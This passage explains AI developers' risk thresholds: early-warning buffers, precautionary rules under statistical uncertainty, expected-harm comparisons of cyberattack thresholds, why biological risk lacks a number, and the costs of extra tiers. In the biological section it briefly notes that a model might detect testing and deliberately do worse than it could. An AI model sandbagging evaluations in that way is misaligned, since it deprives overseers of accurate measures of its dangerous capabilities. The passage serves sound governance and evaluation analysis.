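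Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Relying on expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete, but outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

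The policy's plans for this tier include keeping records of all critical AI development and testing the company's safeguards more rigorously. But in the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current.

### Buffers

An organisation that waits until a model has clearly crossed a threshold may respond too late. Many frameworks therefore add a buffer, which can be an early-warning line, a safety margin or a rule for uncertain cases.

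Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. A developer strengthens its safeguards and controls deployment when its model crosses a yellow line, and suspends development or deployment when the model crosses a red line. In 2024, Anthropic turned one of its thresholds into an early warning. If a model showed that it could copy itself and adapt without human help, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparations, but would no longer automatically apply stricter safeguards.

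A safety margin sets the working threshold below the dangerous one. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold margin, measured in computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict margins with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates.

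The third approach is to apply safeguards whenever a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues list two examples from 2025. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although the company lacked "definitive evidence".

Harm rates also have a zone of ambiguity because of chance. With any result from 13 to 28 harmful responses on a 1,000-prompt test, including A's and B's, an evaluator can't be 95% confident whether the true rate is above or below 2%.

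A precautionary rule would therefore add safeguards from 13 harmful responses upwards, while a rule that required proof that the model had crossed the cutoff would add them only from 29. The precautionary rule causes more false alarms. A model with a true harm rate of 1%, half the cutoff, would still trigger it in about 21% of tests. That rate may be reasonable if a false alarm leads to another round of testing, but it's high if a false alarm blocks the release.

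### Comparing thresholds through expected harm

Each company words its thresholds differently, so outsiders can't easily tell whose are stricter. Anterola and colleagues propose translating them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. They subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, and add up the differences. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API (a connection that lets customers' software use the model), less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for published weights.

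Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $22.5 million, so the model adds $12.5 million. If restricting access cuts that added harm by 90%, it falls to $1.25 million. A company could use such figures to choose a response in proportion to the risk.

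Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of three companies:

| Company and level | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, single level | Help with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
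| Anthropic | No threshold |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the resulting harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold in earlier versions of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026.

Two models from April 2026 show the practical difference. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the more capable model, to selected organisations, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes, but its policy had no cyber threshold that required this or any other measure.

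For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level. The researchers take the $1 billion figure from a California safety law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, not a year's total. The harm and exposure estimates are illustrative. The researchers chose the release factors themselves, assumed that AI doesn't help defenders, and used an estimate of existing cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

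The proposed threshold doesn't depend on those dollar figures. Its lowest tier would require stronger safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Anterola and colleagues chose zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026 and a cutoff such as 5% would be harder to defend.

They would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. This precaution doesn't work, because a single success puts the lower end of the type of interval they chose above zero. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger the tier. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, a model would need at least two successes in ten.

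### Why biological risk got no number

Anterola and colleagues couldn't derive a similar threshold for biological weapons. The number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted each year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but nobody can check them against real attacks.

No existing test fills the gap either. A suitable one would have to be hard enough to separate current models, be independently validated and cover the whole process from planning to release. The closest are Anthropic's trials with human participants, which measure how much a model's help improves people's plans. The company had set a warning level at twice the score people achieved without the model. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times that score and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly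 less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be noise, because the trials were small and came without confidence intervals. A model might also detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could.

The researchers could only describe what a threshold should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates across many scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if it at least roughly doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of those scenarios. This rule is precautionary because a tenth of the scenarios would be enough to trigger it.

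Only help with the difficult physical stages, such as obtaining materials and stabilising the agent, would count. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the later stages together succeed 1% of the time. Perfect planning would double the overall chance of success, but only from 0.5% to 1%. Without this restriction, a threshold based on the ratio could apply even if the model didn't help with those difficult stages.

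### The work behind each tier

Each added cutoff creates another boundary where a model's placement can be disputed. Suppose the cutoffs are 1%, 2% and 5%, and an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 prompts and wants 95% confidence about every cutoff. The evaluator can place the model only if it gives 4 or fewer harmful responses (below 1%), 29 to 38 (between 2% and 5%), or at least 63 (above 5%). No result can place a model between 1% and 2% with that confidence, because ruling out a lower tier requires at least 16 harmful responses and ruling out a higher one requires at most 12. Of the four models, only C can be placed with that confidence. The company would need larger tests or fewer tiers, unless it is willing to act on doubtful placements.

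The company also has to prepare the response for each tier before any model needs it. If it has no working filter or way of vetting customers when B's results arrive, it must either hold B back, as the gate would have done, or waive its own rule. Anthropic's original policy left the later safety levels largely undefined, and Anthropic later concluded that some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible without help from governments or competitors. It chose not to define those levels in a way that made compliance easy, because it thought that would defeat their purpose.

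A company is under most pressure to redefine a tier when one of its models reaches it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously risky model that technically falls short. He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds, even when a crossing doesn't seem to count. A company can revise a badly written threshold without breaking its commitment by applying the old wording to the model that prompted the change and the new wording only to later models.

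Even in a well-run scheme, a small difference in score can matter a lot if neighbouring tiers have very different consequences. In the example, a model with 50 harmful responses is available to vetted customers, while one with 51 is available to nobody. The company could add a cutoff at 4% and keep models between 4% and 5% for supervised use by its own staff. That would make the last step smaller, but the company would have to justify another cutoff and maintain another set of safeguards.
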